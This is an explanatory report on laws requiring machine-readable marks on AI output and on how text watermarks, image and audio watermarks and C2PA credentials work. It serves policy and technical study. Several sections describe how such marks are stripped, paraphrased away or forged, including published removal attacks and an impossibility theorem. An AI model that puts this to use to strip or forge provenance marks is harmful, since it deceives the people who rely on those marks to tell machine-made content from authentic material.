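# Legal Mandates for Machine-Readable Marking of AI Output When Marks Are Cheap to Remove

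## What the marking laws require and how marks are lost

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video that people often cannot tell apart from the work of a camera or a human author. Several governments have adopted marking laws, which require the companies behind these systems to put a signal on their output so that software can later recognise it as machine-made. The European Union imposes this duty in Article 50(2) of its AI Act, adopted in 2024. China has had labelling rules in force since September 2025, and California has an AI Transparency Act. The signals that all three require are easy to remove. A website can destroy one by accident when it recompresses an upload, and a person who wants to remove one can often do so easily. How much a law can then require of the company that applied the signal depends a good deal on the exact wording of the duty and on how the signal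 was lost.

### Marks, visible labels and who owes them

A mark is any machine-readable sign, in or attached to content, that an AI system made or altered it. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption, an icon or a spoken announcement. People often call both "watermarks", but the AI Act makes one party responsible for marks and another for visible labels.

A provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, must mark the system's output. A deployer, which uses an AI system in a professional capacity, must put visible labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos that falsely appear authentic) and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of official answers to common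 questions, a deployer cannot simply rely on the provider's embedded mark. People must be able to perceive the label without any special tool.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026, hereafter the Guidelines), which interpret Article 50, illustrate the split with a person who uses an app to make deepfakes for a family Christmas card. The app's provider must mark the pictures, but the person sending the card does not have to label them, because the Act excludes purely personal use from a deployer's duties.

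Private users therefore have no obligations under Article 50, even when they post deepfakes on social media, and neither do platforms that merely carry other people's content. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks but cannot require them to. One company can hold several roles. A social network that offers its own image generator is also the provider of that generator, and a firm that retrains someone else's system and releases it under its own brand becomes the provider of a new system. An open-source licence does not exempt anyone who releases a finished system. The article's wording does not cover developers who publish a model without a system around it, though the Commission would like them to build marking in.

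### The kinds of mark

A statistical watermark is an imperceptible pattern spread through the content itself, such as tiny shifts in an image's pixels or a slight bias in a language model's word choices. A detector, the software or service that checks content for a mark, finds the pattern with a secret key or a model trained to recognize it.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, showing, for instance, which system made the file and when. A cryptographic signature makes any later change to the record detectable. The main example is C2PA Content Credentials, a format maintained by a coalition of technology and media companies.

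A provenance log is the provider's record of its outputs. Somebody can later check a file against it, often using a fingerprint, which is a short descriptor computed from the content that still matches after small changes to the content.

*Recital 133* (2024), part of the explanatory preamble to the European Union's AI Act, lists logging and fingerprints as suitable techniques alongside watermarks and metadata, although a log adds nothing to the content and so is a mark only in a loose sense. Under the recital, a company may also apply the technique in either the finished system or the underlying model, so a small firm that builds on somebody else's model can rely on marking already done there.

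### Article 50(2), phrase by phrase

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, sets out the marking duty in three sentences. The duty applies to providers of AI systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content". The Commission treats these four types as a complete list but interprets them broadly, so virtual reality counts as video. Content that mixes human and machine work is also covered.

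Providers must ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format". The European Commission interprets this in the Guidelines to mean that software can easily recognise and extract the mark without human help. A caption under a picture does not meet this requirement, though a provider may add one.

Providers have a separate duty to make outputs "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". For every mark it uses, a provider must make a means of detection available to people who may come across the content, so a mark that only its maker can read is not enough. The duty covers only the provider's own output, so providers do not have to build a tool that recognises AI content in general. The mark also does not have to identify the person who wrote the prompt, and the Commission warns against processing that information for marking purposes, on data protection grounds.

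The next sentence of the article requires the technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The Commission's Guidelines define each term. A reliable solution accurately distinguishes the provider's AI content from other content under normal conditions, and a robust one does so under altered conditions, including deliberate attack. An interoperable solution works across different companies' systems, so detection does not require knowing in advance whose tool made the file. "Effective" is the vaguest term. It covers whether the marks can be detected and so help people distinguish AI content, which overlaps heavily with reliability.

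The same sentence requires these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", and lets the provider take into account what a solution costs, the limits of each kind of content, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Plain text, for instance, has no file wrapper to hold metadata. On cost, the Commission gives the example of a car's built-in navigation system. Metadata alone can be enough if the maker also takes effective technical measures to keep the output from leaving the vehicle, since an elaborate watermark would add very little protection against deception. Feasibility and the state of the art are objective, so a provider cannot lower either standard by citing its own lack of resources.

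These softening words apply only to the four qualities. The sentence that imposes the two duties has no qualifier, so on a literal reading a provider must always mark its output and always make detection possible, and only the quality of the work is open to argument. The Commission does not always follow that reading. In its Guidelines, it accepts that video games and similar real-time applications may go unmarked where marking is not feasible, as long as nobody stores or spreads the content and the people exposed to it know that it comes from AI. It also exempts some industrial systems whose output is strictly technical and stays within a limited group of professionals, with safeguards against leaks. Both exemptions are sensible, but neither appears in the Act, and they rest on the Commission's view of proportionality.

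The article does not state that a provider must use more than one kind of mark, and the Guidelines permit a single technique if it meets the whole standard. However, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, concluded that no technique currently has all four required qualities. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice therefore generally calls for layered marking, with signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on the same output.

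### Outputs outside the duty

The last sentence of Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. It also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting and prosecuting crime. Because of the words "to the extent", the exemption can cover some of a system's output and not the rest. A chatbot must mark a summary it writes of a letter, for example, but not a letter in which it only corrects the spelling. The Commission's examples of exempt editing in the Guidelines include noise reduction, minor cropping, red-eye removal, transcription and translation. Translation is a surprising example, since the machine produces every word, but the Commission seems to reason that the meaning remains the author's. Faegre Drinker notes that the Commission added translation only in the final version.

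Other exclusions come only from the Commission. It reasons that the article exists to protect people from deception, so content that people do not perceive, or do not interpret and act on, falls outside its purpose. It therefore excludes messages that pass only between machines, such as two AI agents, as well as an agent's intermediate reasoning. An email that an agent writes to a person still needs a mark. The Commission also excludes very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, and the intermediate stages of a film or game production, but not the final product.

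The Guidelines also exclude source code from the duty, along with configuration files and natural-language comments that form an integral part of the code. A chatbot's answer to a programming question, with three paragraphs of explanation and a block of code, would therefore seem to need a mark only on the explanation. This is the least secure of the exclusions, and a court could interpret the duty differently. Article 50(2) covers "text" without any exception for programs, and the Commission defines text as characters in sequence that humans can read and interpret, which fits code rather well. The Commission bases the exclusion instead on the purpose of code, which is for a computer to execute it.

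### Legal force and dates of the European texts

The four relevant texts differ considerably in legal force. The AI Act is binding law throughout the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, is a binding amendment to the AI Act. It gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The legislature wanted their providers to be able to adapt without disrupting the market. The legal writer Luiza Jarovsky noted the end of this grace period on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The duty now covers both old and new systems, but providers need not retroactively mark content that their systems generated before 2 August 2026.

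The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is voluntary. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts drafted it with input from over 180 stakeholders (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). One section covers marking by providers, and the other covers labelling by deployers. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266 signatories, 103 of which signed the provider section. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, xAI or DeepSeek.

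Signing the Code gives a provider a practical advantage but no presumption of conformity, so authorities and courts need not assume that a signatory complies with the Act. Recital 41 of the adopted Omnibus text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), rules out that presumption and gives such codes only "limited legal effect". Faegre Drinker also tells clients that the Code is no safe harbour. The Commission and the AI Board have judged the Code adequate, but the Commission overstates its legal effect when it calls adherence a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance. In practice, authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory keeps to the Code. They expect a provider outside it to justify its own measures, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and may send it more requests for information.

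The Commission's Guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission has promised to revise the Guidelines as it gains experience. They still matter because the authorities that enforce Article 50 will start from them. National market surveillance authorities oversee most systems. The Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines.

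### China and California

China's rules distinguish "explicit" identifiers, which are visible labels, from "implicit" ones, which are machine-readable marks. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released the rules on 14 March 2025 with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, and both have applied since 1 September 2025. They bind online services that generate content and, as Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) reports, services that distribute it. Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the implicit identifier to be in the file's metadata, whereas EU law lists the qualities a mark must have and leaves the technique open. Providers in China therefore know exactly which technique to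 use, but a screenshot defeats it. China partly compensates with a rule that the EU's Article 50 lacks. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) explains that nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the identifiers, or supply tools for doing so. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the companies that took steps to comply when enforcement began.

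California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942, 2024) is narrower. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that gives their name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users the option of a visible label and supply a free detection tool. The durability requirement is more explicit than Article 50(2)'s. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Assembly Bill 853, signed in October 2025, moved the Act's effective date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

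### Four ways a mark fails

Ordinary processing can remove a mark unintentionally, usually through compression, cropping, screenshots or light editing. For example, a newspaper that resizes a picture for its website may strip the metadata without knowing it was there.

Removal is a deliberate change meant to make the mark undetectable. It differs from ordinary loss in the purpose of the person responsible, since the same crop or conversion can be either. A detector cannot distinguish the two from the resulting file. This is a problem for a rule like China's, which depends on intent, because the file will rarely prove malice.

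Marks can also be forged. Someone places a provider's mark on content that the provider's system did not make, such as a genuine photograph that a politician wants the public to think is fake. Forgery differs from a false positive, in which a detector reports a mark that is not there, because a forged mark is present and the detector reads it correctly.

In the remaining case, nobody ever marked the content. It may predate August 2026 or fall under an exemption, or the provider may have ignored the law. It may also come from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, in a copy that does no marking. More robust marks would not help with any of this content. A reader also cannot conclude from a missing mark that a person made the content, because an AI system may have made it and the mark may have been lost, removed or never applied.

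## Statistical watermarks: how they work and what survives

A statistical watermark is part of the words, pixels or sound, so it remains when someone copies the content, such as by pasting a chatbot's answer into an email. This makes it the main option for plain text. But the pattern has to fit into choices that make no difference to the reader, and some content has very few such choices.

### Marking text one token at a time

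A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might give "grey" 50%, "overcast" 40% and "windy" 10%. The text watermarks that AI companies now use alter this random choice. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to give each candidate a score that looks random to anyone without the key, then favours candidates with high scores. Anyone with the key can later recalculate the scores from the text and check whether high ones occur more often than they would by chance.

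Some schemes favour certain tokens by shifting the model's probabilities. In the best-known example (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023), the key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list at every step, and the software gives every green token a fixed boost. If the boost doubles a token's odds, an even choice between a green "grey" and a red "overcast" becomes two to one in favour of "grey". This slightly changes how the model writes. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the loss of quality as modest but measurable, usually as a rise in perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model.

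Other schemes leave the probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is the same for the players, but someone who knows pi could later work out from the list of moves where they came from.

SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, normally changes only the randomness. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates using the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. In the weather example it might draw "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once. The key and the four preceding tokens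 ("today was cold and") give each word a 0 or a 1 for every round. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the word with the higher score in each pair advances, with ties settled by chance. If "grey" has a 0 in the first round and the others have a 1, "grey" advances only if it is paired with another "grey". Two more rounds, each with its own scores, leave one word, which the model writes. Winning words tend to have more 1s than chance would give them, and this surplus is the watermark.

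Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. That would require about a billion draws per token, so they also describe a faster calculation that avoids drawing the candidates one by one. On the model they timed, the watermark added 0.57% to the time needed to generate a token.

The tournament preserves the model's probabilities when each match has two competitors. If the draw produces one "grey" and one "overcast", each is equally likely to have the better score, so across many contexts each wins half the time, as in an ordinary random pick. Matches with three competitors distort the probabilities. An ordinary pick from two "greys" and one "overcast" would give "grey" two times in three, but the tournament gives it only seven times in twelve, because both copies of "grey" have the same score and so win or lose together. Larger matches leave a stronger mark but reduce quality somewhat,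 and providers can choose them if detection matters more to them.

Google tested the two-competitor setting on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rate for marked and unmarked text differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, neither statistically significant. People who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure and Google ran the test on its own product, but a noticeable loss of quality would probably have shown up in a sample of that size. The design's one known drawback is that, with a fixed key, several answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than they otherwise would.

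### The detector's score

To check a passage, the detector recalculates each token's scores. It needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. SynthID-Text's basic score is the average of the 0s and 1s across all tokens and rounds. Text written without the key should average about one half, and marked text should average more.

How far a score must exceed chance to count as evidence of a watermark depends on the passage's length. In a simplified scheme, each token scores 0 or 1, and a token that scores 1 is "favoured". About half the tokens in an unmarked passage will be favoured by chance, so a passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100. The standard deviation of the count is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.07. If the detector finds 120 favoured tokens, the z-score, which is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations, is 20/√50 ≈ 2.83.

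A provider that sets its threshold at a z-score of 2.33 accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the detector wrongly reports about one unmarked passage in every hundred as marked. The example passage scores above this threshold. For a given share of favoured tokens, quadrupling the length doubles the score, so a passage of 50 tokens with the same 60% share would score only 1.41 and fail, while one of 800 tokens would score 5.66.

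Google also offers a detector trained on marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, uses the z-score for SynthID-Text instead, on the grounds that a trained detector's results depend on its training texts. That is a serious weakness in legal use, where a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

Unlike either kind of detector, the commercial software that guesses from a text's style whether a machine wrote it has no key. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) cites a limit on such guessing that Sadasivan and colleagues proved. The limit applies to AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written passage higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC cannot exceed ½ + d − d²/2, where d measures how far apart human and machine writing are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). As models write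 more like people, d shrinks and the best possible detector approaches chance. A watermark adds a difference that does not depend on style, although editing can shrink that difference too.

### Short text, predictable text and code

A watermark cannot leave a signal when the model has no real choice of token. Delbianco and colleagues give the arithmetic for a tournament with a single round. Let C be the chance that two draws from the model's probabilities produce the same token. If they do, the token is equally likely to score 0 or 1. If the tokens differ, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so it scores 1 three times in four. The chance that the model writes a favoured token, one that scores 1, is therefore ½ + (1 − C)/4.

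When two tokens are equally likely, C is ½ and the model writes a favoured token 62.5% of the time. An average marked passage then reaches the 2.33 threshold after about 87 tokens. If the model is 95% sure of each token, the share of favoured tokens falls to about 52.4% and the passage needs some 2,300 tokens. If the model is certain of each token, C is 1 and no passage is long enough to reach the threshold. Additional rounds extract more evidence from each token, but each adds less than the one before, and none helps when the model is certain.

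Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Much computer code is similar, since a different symbol would break the program. Dathathri and colleagues report that larger and more advanced models tend to choose their next token with less randomness, and that training on human feedback can reduce the randomness further. Text watermarks may therefore get harder to detect as models improve, even if nobody tries to remove them.

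Nemecek and colleagues measured how much watermarking affects the quality of a model's output. Outsiders cannot switch off the watermark in Gemini or Claude, so the researchers ran Google's public SynthID-Text code, in its two-competitor setting, on two open-weight models. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times: once with the watermark, once without it from the same random starting number (or seed), and once without it from a different seed. The answer from a different seed is a control, because any two runs of a model differ somewhat. A difference counts against the watermark only if it is larger than the one a new seed produces. Each model also wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems in all three conditions. The researchers fixed in advance how large a change would count as a real loss of quality.

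| Measurement | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity of prose from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of marked prose in blind comparisons by an AI judge | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed their tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
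| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC, marked against unmarked prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, marked against unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark affected prose no more than a new random seed did. It had no measurable effect on Gemma's code, but Llama's marked programs passed their tests about three percentage points less often, and the control showed no comparable drop. This may be because the ten solutions to each problem used the same key and so resembled each other, which would count one unlucky choice several times. The loss is small either way. An earlier study tested a scheme that shifts the probabilities at every token. It found that the watermark made code less correct, and that marking only the less predictable tokens largely fixed this. The complaint that watermarks ruin code therefore applies much more to that scheme than to SynthID-Text.

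The watermark did poorly on detection. The detection rows for prose give the true-positive rate, the share of marked passages the detector finds, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 200 tokens, the detector missed three in five marked passages. On code, the detector did barely better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, and fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens.

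The 200-token figures matter because the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to watermark free-form text above that length. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). A threshold chosen to protect quality may be too short for reliable detection. Delbianco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simulated one-round watermark. After they replaced a tenth of the tokens in 200-token passages, their detector confirmed the mark in only 24% of them, and two thirds of the results were inconclusive.

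Nemecek and colleagues tested only English prompts and two fairly small models, and they used the plain average score rather than the trained detector that Google also supplies. A company's own system might do better. The study's result on code also has less legal weight than the researchers give it, because they treat code as subject to the same duty as other output, whereas the Commission's Guidelines exclude source code. If a court rejected that exclusion, providers would have a duty that this kind of watermark cannot come close to meeting.

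### Claude's watermark and the August 2026 dispute

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate. It chose a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the randomness, and users cannot switch the mark off. The mark applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to the EU. Google had been marking Gemini's text for two years with little public attention, but within days of Anthropic's announcement thousands of people were arguing about it online.

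Nemecek and colleagues sort complaints about the watermark into four claims: that it makes the output worse, secretly identifies users, is easy for anyone to remove, and is impossible to escape. The last two contradict each other. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider reporting, dozens of people posted that they had cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark. Some worried that a trace of AI would show up in their work for clients. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations.

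The evidence on quality mostly supports Anthropic, though it comes from Google's models, open-weight models and Anthropic's own internal tests. The claim about surveillance is harder to settle. SynthID-Text as published encodes nothing about the user, and Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key could identify a user. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could identify customers without hiding a message in the text, by giving each customer a different key and checking which key detects the watermark. They have no evidence that Anthropic does this, but nobody outside the company could tell from the text alone, so for now users have only Anthropic's denial.

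Developers quickly published tools they said would remove the mark. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, reports that one had passed 14,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by 19 August. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody had published evidence that it worked. The stars are a sign of demand for such a tool, but not evidence about the strength of the watermark.

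A more practical problem is that the mark shows that Claude was involved in producing a text, not that Claude wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* notes that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark because Claude tidied or translated it. Anthropic replies that correcting grammar usually leaves too few of Claude's own words for the mark to register. It does mark translations, since Claude chooses every word. The Commission's Guidelines exempt translation from the marking duty, so an author's translated article could trigger a detector even though the Guidelines don't require a mark.

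Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which the company keeps up to date, now lists text watermarks for models as old as Opus 3. Anthropic offers the detector only to selected organisations. For Opus 3 and several models of the 4.5 and 4.6 generations, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Developers change these settings for many reasons, so some will weaken the mark without having thought about watermarks.

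OpenAI built a text watermark but chose not to release it. It explained in 2024 that the mark was easy to get around, that even a low error rate would wrongly flag many people when used at scale, and that watermarking would burden non-native speakers who rely on AI to help them write. According to Axios, OpenAI was still watermarking mainly images and audio in August 2026.

### Images, audio and video

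An image has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph of text does. In SynthID-Image, Google's system for images and video frames, one neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished picture and a matching network detects it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) explains that this lets the same watermark work with any generator, but strictly limits how much it may alter the picture. A stronger pattern survives more damage and can carry a longer message, such as which model made the image, but people are more likely to see it. Other schemes add the pattern during generation, for example by changing the random noise from which the picture starts.

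Gowal and colleagues test their watermark against everyday changes, such as compression and simple geometric edits, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% used in the text experiments. Their system had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. According to *Dream machine* (2026), Google said in May 2026 that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion items across its products, and was extending it to other companies, including OpenAI and the voice generator ElevenLabs.

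*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that SynthID-Image survives common edits more than 99% of the time. This figure needs some caution because the survey cites the same reference for it as for its SynthID-Text entry. The survey also lists a research scheme with over 90% detection after severe cropping, and another that survives printing and photographing. Ordinary handling is therefore much less likely to destroy a good image watermark than to destroy signed metadata, which a single upload can strip.

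Video watermarks also have to survive compression and cropping. *VideoMarkBench* (May 2025) found that researchers had largely neglected the robustness of video watermarks, and introduced the first systematic benchmark, which tests four watermarks against twelve kinds of change to the video. Providers that claim their watermarks are robust have fewer independent results to cite for video than for images.

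What counts as ordinary processing is changing fastest in audio. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested three watermarks against familiar compression formats and against neural codecs, which use a neural network to store sound compactly and then rebuild it. After MP3 or AAC compression, the detectors found the mark in 97–100% of clips. After one neural codec, they found two of the watermarks in no clips and the third in 7%. After another, detection rates ranged from zero to over 99%. Two of the watermarks were trained against a related codec, and they did far better than the one that scored zero.

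*NeuMark* (2026) reports the same pattern for watermarks that work directly on the sound wave, which remain strong under conventional processing but degrade severely under neural codecs. These codecs rebuild a recording from a short description, which is likely to omit a pattern too faint for people to hear. If phone and messaging services adopt them, a voice clip could lose its mark on an ordinary call, and robustness against MP3 would be a poor guide to what survives in practice.

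### The impossibility theorem

These results all concern particular watermarks, and a better design might do better. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without a significant loss of quality, and as weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. The paper proves that no design can be strong if two premises hold.

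One premise is that the attacker can tell whether a changed response answers the prompt as well as the original did. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and that enough such changes can lead from one good response to any other. If both hold, an efficient attacker can turn a marked response into one that is at least as good and that the detector will probably report as unmarked. The attacker does not need the key or knowledge of which watermark the provider uses, and can work with weaker models than the one that wrote the response.

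The reason is that a watermark with a low false-positive rate, one that rarely flags innocent content, can mark only a small share of the good responses to a prompt. An attacker who moves among the good responses without regard to the key will therefore almost certainly end at an unmarked one. In the extended version of the theorem, the attacker's chance of success comes arbitrarily close to one minus the false-positive rate, the highest possible for any attacker.

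Both premises are open to challenge. Zhang and colleagues assume that checking a response is easier than producing one, but acknowledge that they have no formal proof. The assumption about small changes fails for a prompt with only one correct answer. That exception doesn't help providers, because a response with no alternatives leaves no room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues expect both premises to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

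The theorem does not make every watermark useless, as Delbianco and colleagues stress. It does not apply to weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues themselves think are worth having against careless or low-effort users. It also shows only that the effort of removal grows manageably, not that it is small. The attacker in the theorem needs only an equally good response to the prompt, which may have a different meaning. That is enough for a student who wants any essay that will earn the same grade, but somebody who needs one particular false statement, or one particular face in a picture, has a harder task than the theorem describes.

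The theorem rules out a legal duty to make marks that nobody can ever remove, at least where its premises hold. A law could still require marks to withstand specified changes. Gowal and colleagues also write that perfect security is impossible, and that they concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive.

### What removal has cost in published tests

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument by attacking three text watermarks from 2023. The attack lowered the average z-scores from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the 1.645 threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. An AI judge preferred the original texts by less than 0.1 on a scale where 1 would be a strong preference every time. Two image watermarks also dropped below the threshold, with a similarly small loss of quality. The researchers used research-grade graphics processors and freely available models weaker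 than the ones they attacked. They describe the procedure as inefficient because they designed it to work on any watermark, not to be fast. The quality scores cover only successful attempts, so they understate the quality an attacker could lose in a failed one.

Simpler changes have mixed results. Nemecek and colleagues summarise published work showing that a text watermark largely survives light editing, and survives in a marked passage mixed into human writing if enough of the marked words remain. Paraphrasing by another model substantially weakens it, and translation destroys it. Their conclusion that this evidence refutes the charge that anyone can easily remove the mark is too generous, because a chatbot can now paraphrase a page in seconds, with hardly more work for the user than light editing. Dathathri and colleagues defend the watermark more convincingly by arguing that paraphrasing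 usually alters the text significantly.

Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, and adds that one may then doubt whether the text is still AI-generated. That doubt is reasonable if a person did the rewriting. If another model did it, the text is still AI-generated but has lost its first watermark. It may also have gained a new one. Claude watermarks translations, so a text translated by Claude will carry its watermark, whichever system wrote the original. An open-weight model run on a private computer may add no watermark.

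## Signed metadata: what it proves and how it is lost

Signed metadata can hold a file's whole history, while an invisible watermark can hold very little information. Anyone can check the metadata without a secret key. But it is stored separately from the content, so a person can copy the image, sound or text and leave the metadata behind.

### Inside a Content Credential

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the Content Credentials format, has Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on its steering committee, according to a guide by the news industry standards body IPTC (2026).

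Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a flooded street. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how the generator's software then builds a record called a manifest. The software starts with statements about the picture, called assertions, which can say that an AI model created it and which program ran the model.

Another assertion ties the record to the file through a link that C2PA calls a hard binding. The software runs the file's data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. The same data always give the same string, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one.

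The software then lists the assertions and a hash of each in one document, called the claim, and signs it. The signer computes the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. If someone changes "made by AI" to "taken with a camera", the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also correct the hash, the signature no longer matches the claim. One signature therefore covers both the statements and the picture.

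A public key does not identify its owner, so a company called a certificate authority verifies the owner and issues a certificate linking them to the key, much as for secure websites. C2PA maintains a Trust List of the authorities it accepts. A time-stamp from a trusted service shows that the certificate was valid at signing, so the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires.

If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the format, the program adds its own manifest, with a new hash, and keeps the old manifest as history. A checking tool then compares the picture with the newest manifest.

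C2PA began testing products against its specification and a set of security requirements in June 2025. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, and that more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. It also reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the format, so most software that writes credentials has probably not gone through this testing.

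### What a valid signature proves

A checking tool reports a credential as "valid" if nobody has changed the record or the content since signing. It reports the credential as "trusted" if the signer is also on the Trust List. Anyone can make their own certificate and sign with it, so a credential that is valid but not trusted shows that somebody signed the record, but not that anyone has verified who.

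Even a trusted credential usually identifies a product rather than a person. IPTC explains that under the current rules, the camera, editing program or image generator signs the manifest. A newspaper that wants its own name on a photograph adds a separate statement with a second certificate, which costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars or euros a year. This arrangement suits AI marking well because the important fact there is which system produced the content.

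C2PA's checks cover whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and remain unaltered, but not whether they are true. A signed photograph of a 2019 flood is still correctly signed when someone posts it as last night's news. The checking tool only extracts what the signer put there and does not examine the picture for signs of AI, so a signer who doesn't mention the AI model also gets a valid credential.

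A missing credential proves even less, and like any missing mark it does not show that a person made the file. C2PA advises people to treat content without a credential cautiously, and IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. Distrusting files for this reason is premature while so many authentic photographs have never had a credential or have lost it in circulation.

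C2PA's specification also lets someone who builds a file into a new work deliberately remove some of the older assertions, such as a thumbnail, if the new record notes the removal. They may not remove the hard binding or the list of actions, where any statement that an AI model created the content normally appears. That statement should therefore survive any removal that follows the rules.

However, few tools support this kind of removal yet. IPTC therefore recommends that news publishers delete all earlier credentials before publication and sign a new one containing only what they will vouch for. This protects sources, since the location or exact time of filming might expose them. Following the advice for an AI-made illustration would also delete the generator's statement unless the publisher repeated it, and the new credential would not show that an earlier one had existed.

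### Screenshots, uploads and copied text

A hard binding breaks when the data it covers change. Recompressing a photograph changes its data and so its hash, even if no viewer could see the difference. The software often discards the old record, and if it copies the record into the new file, the check fails because the record no longer matches the picture. A screenshot is a new file made from whatever is on the screen, so it doesn't contain the old record.

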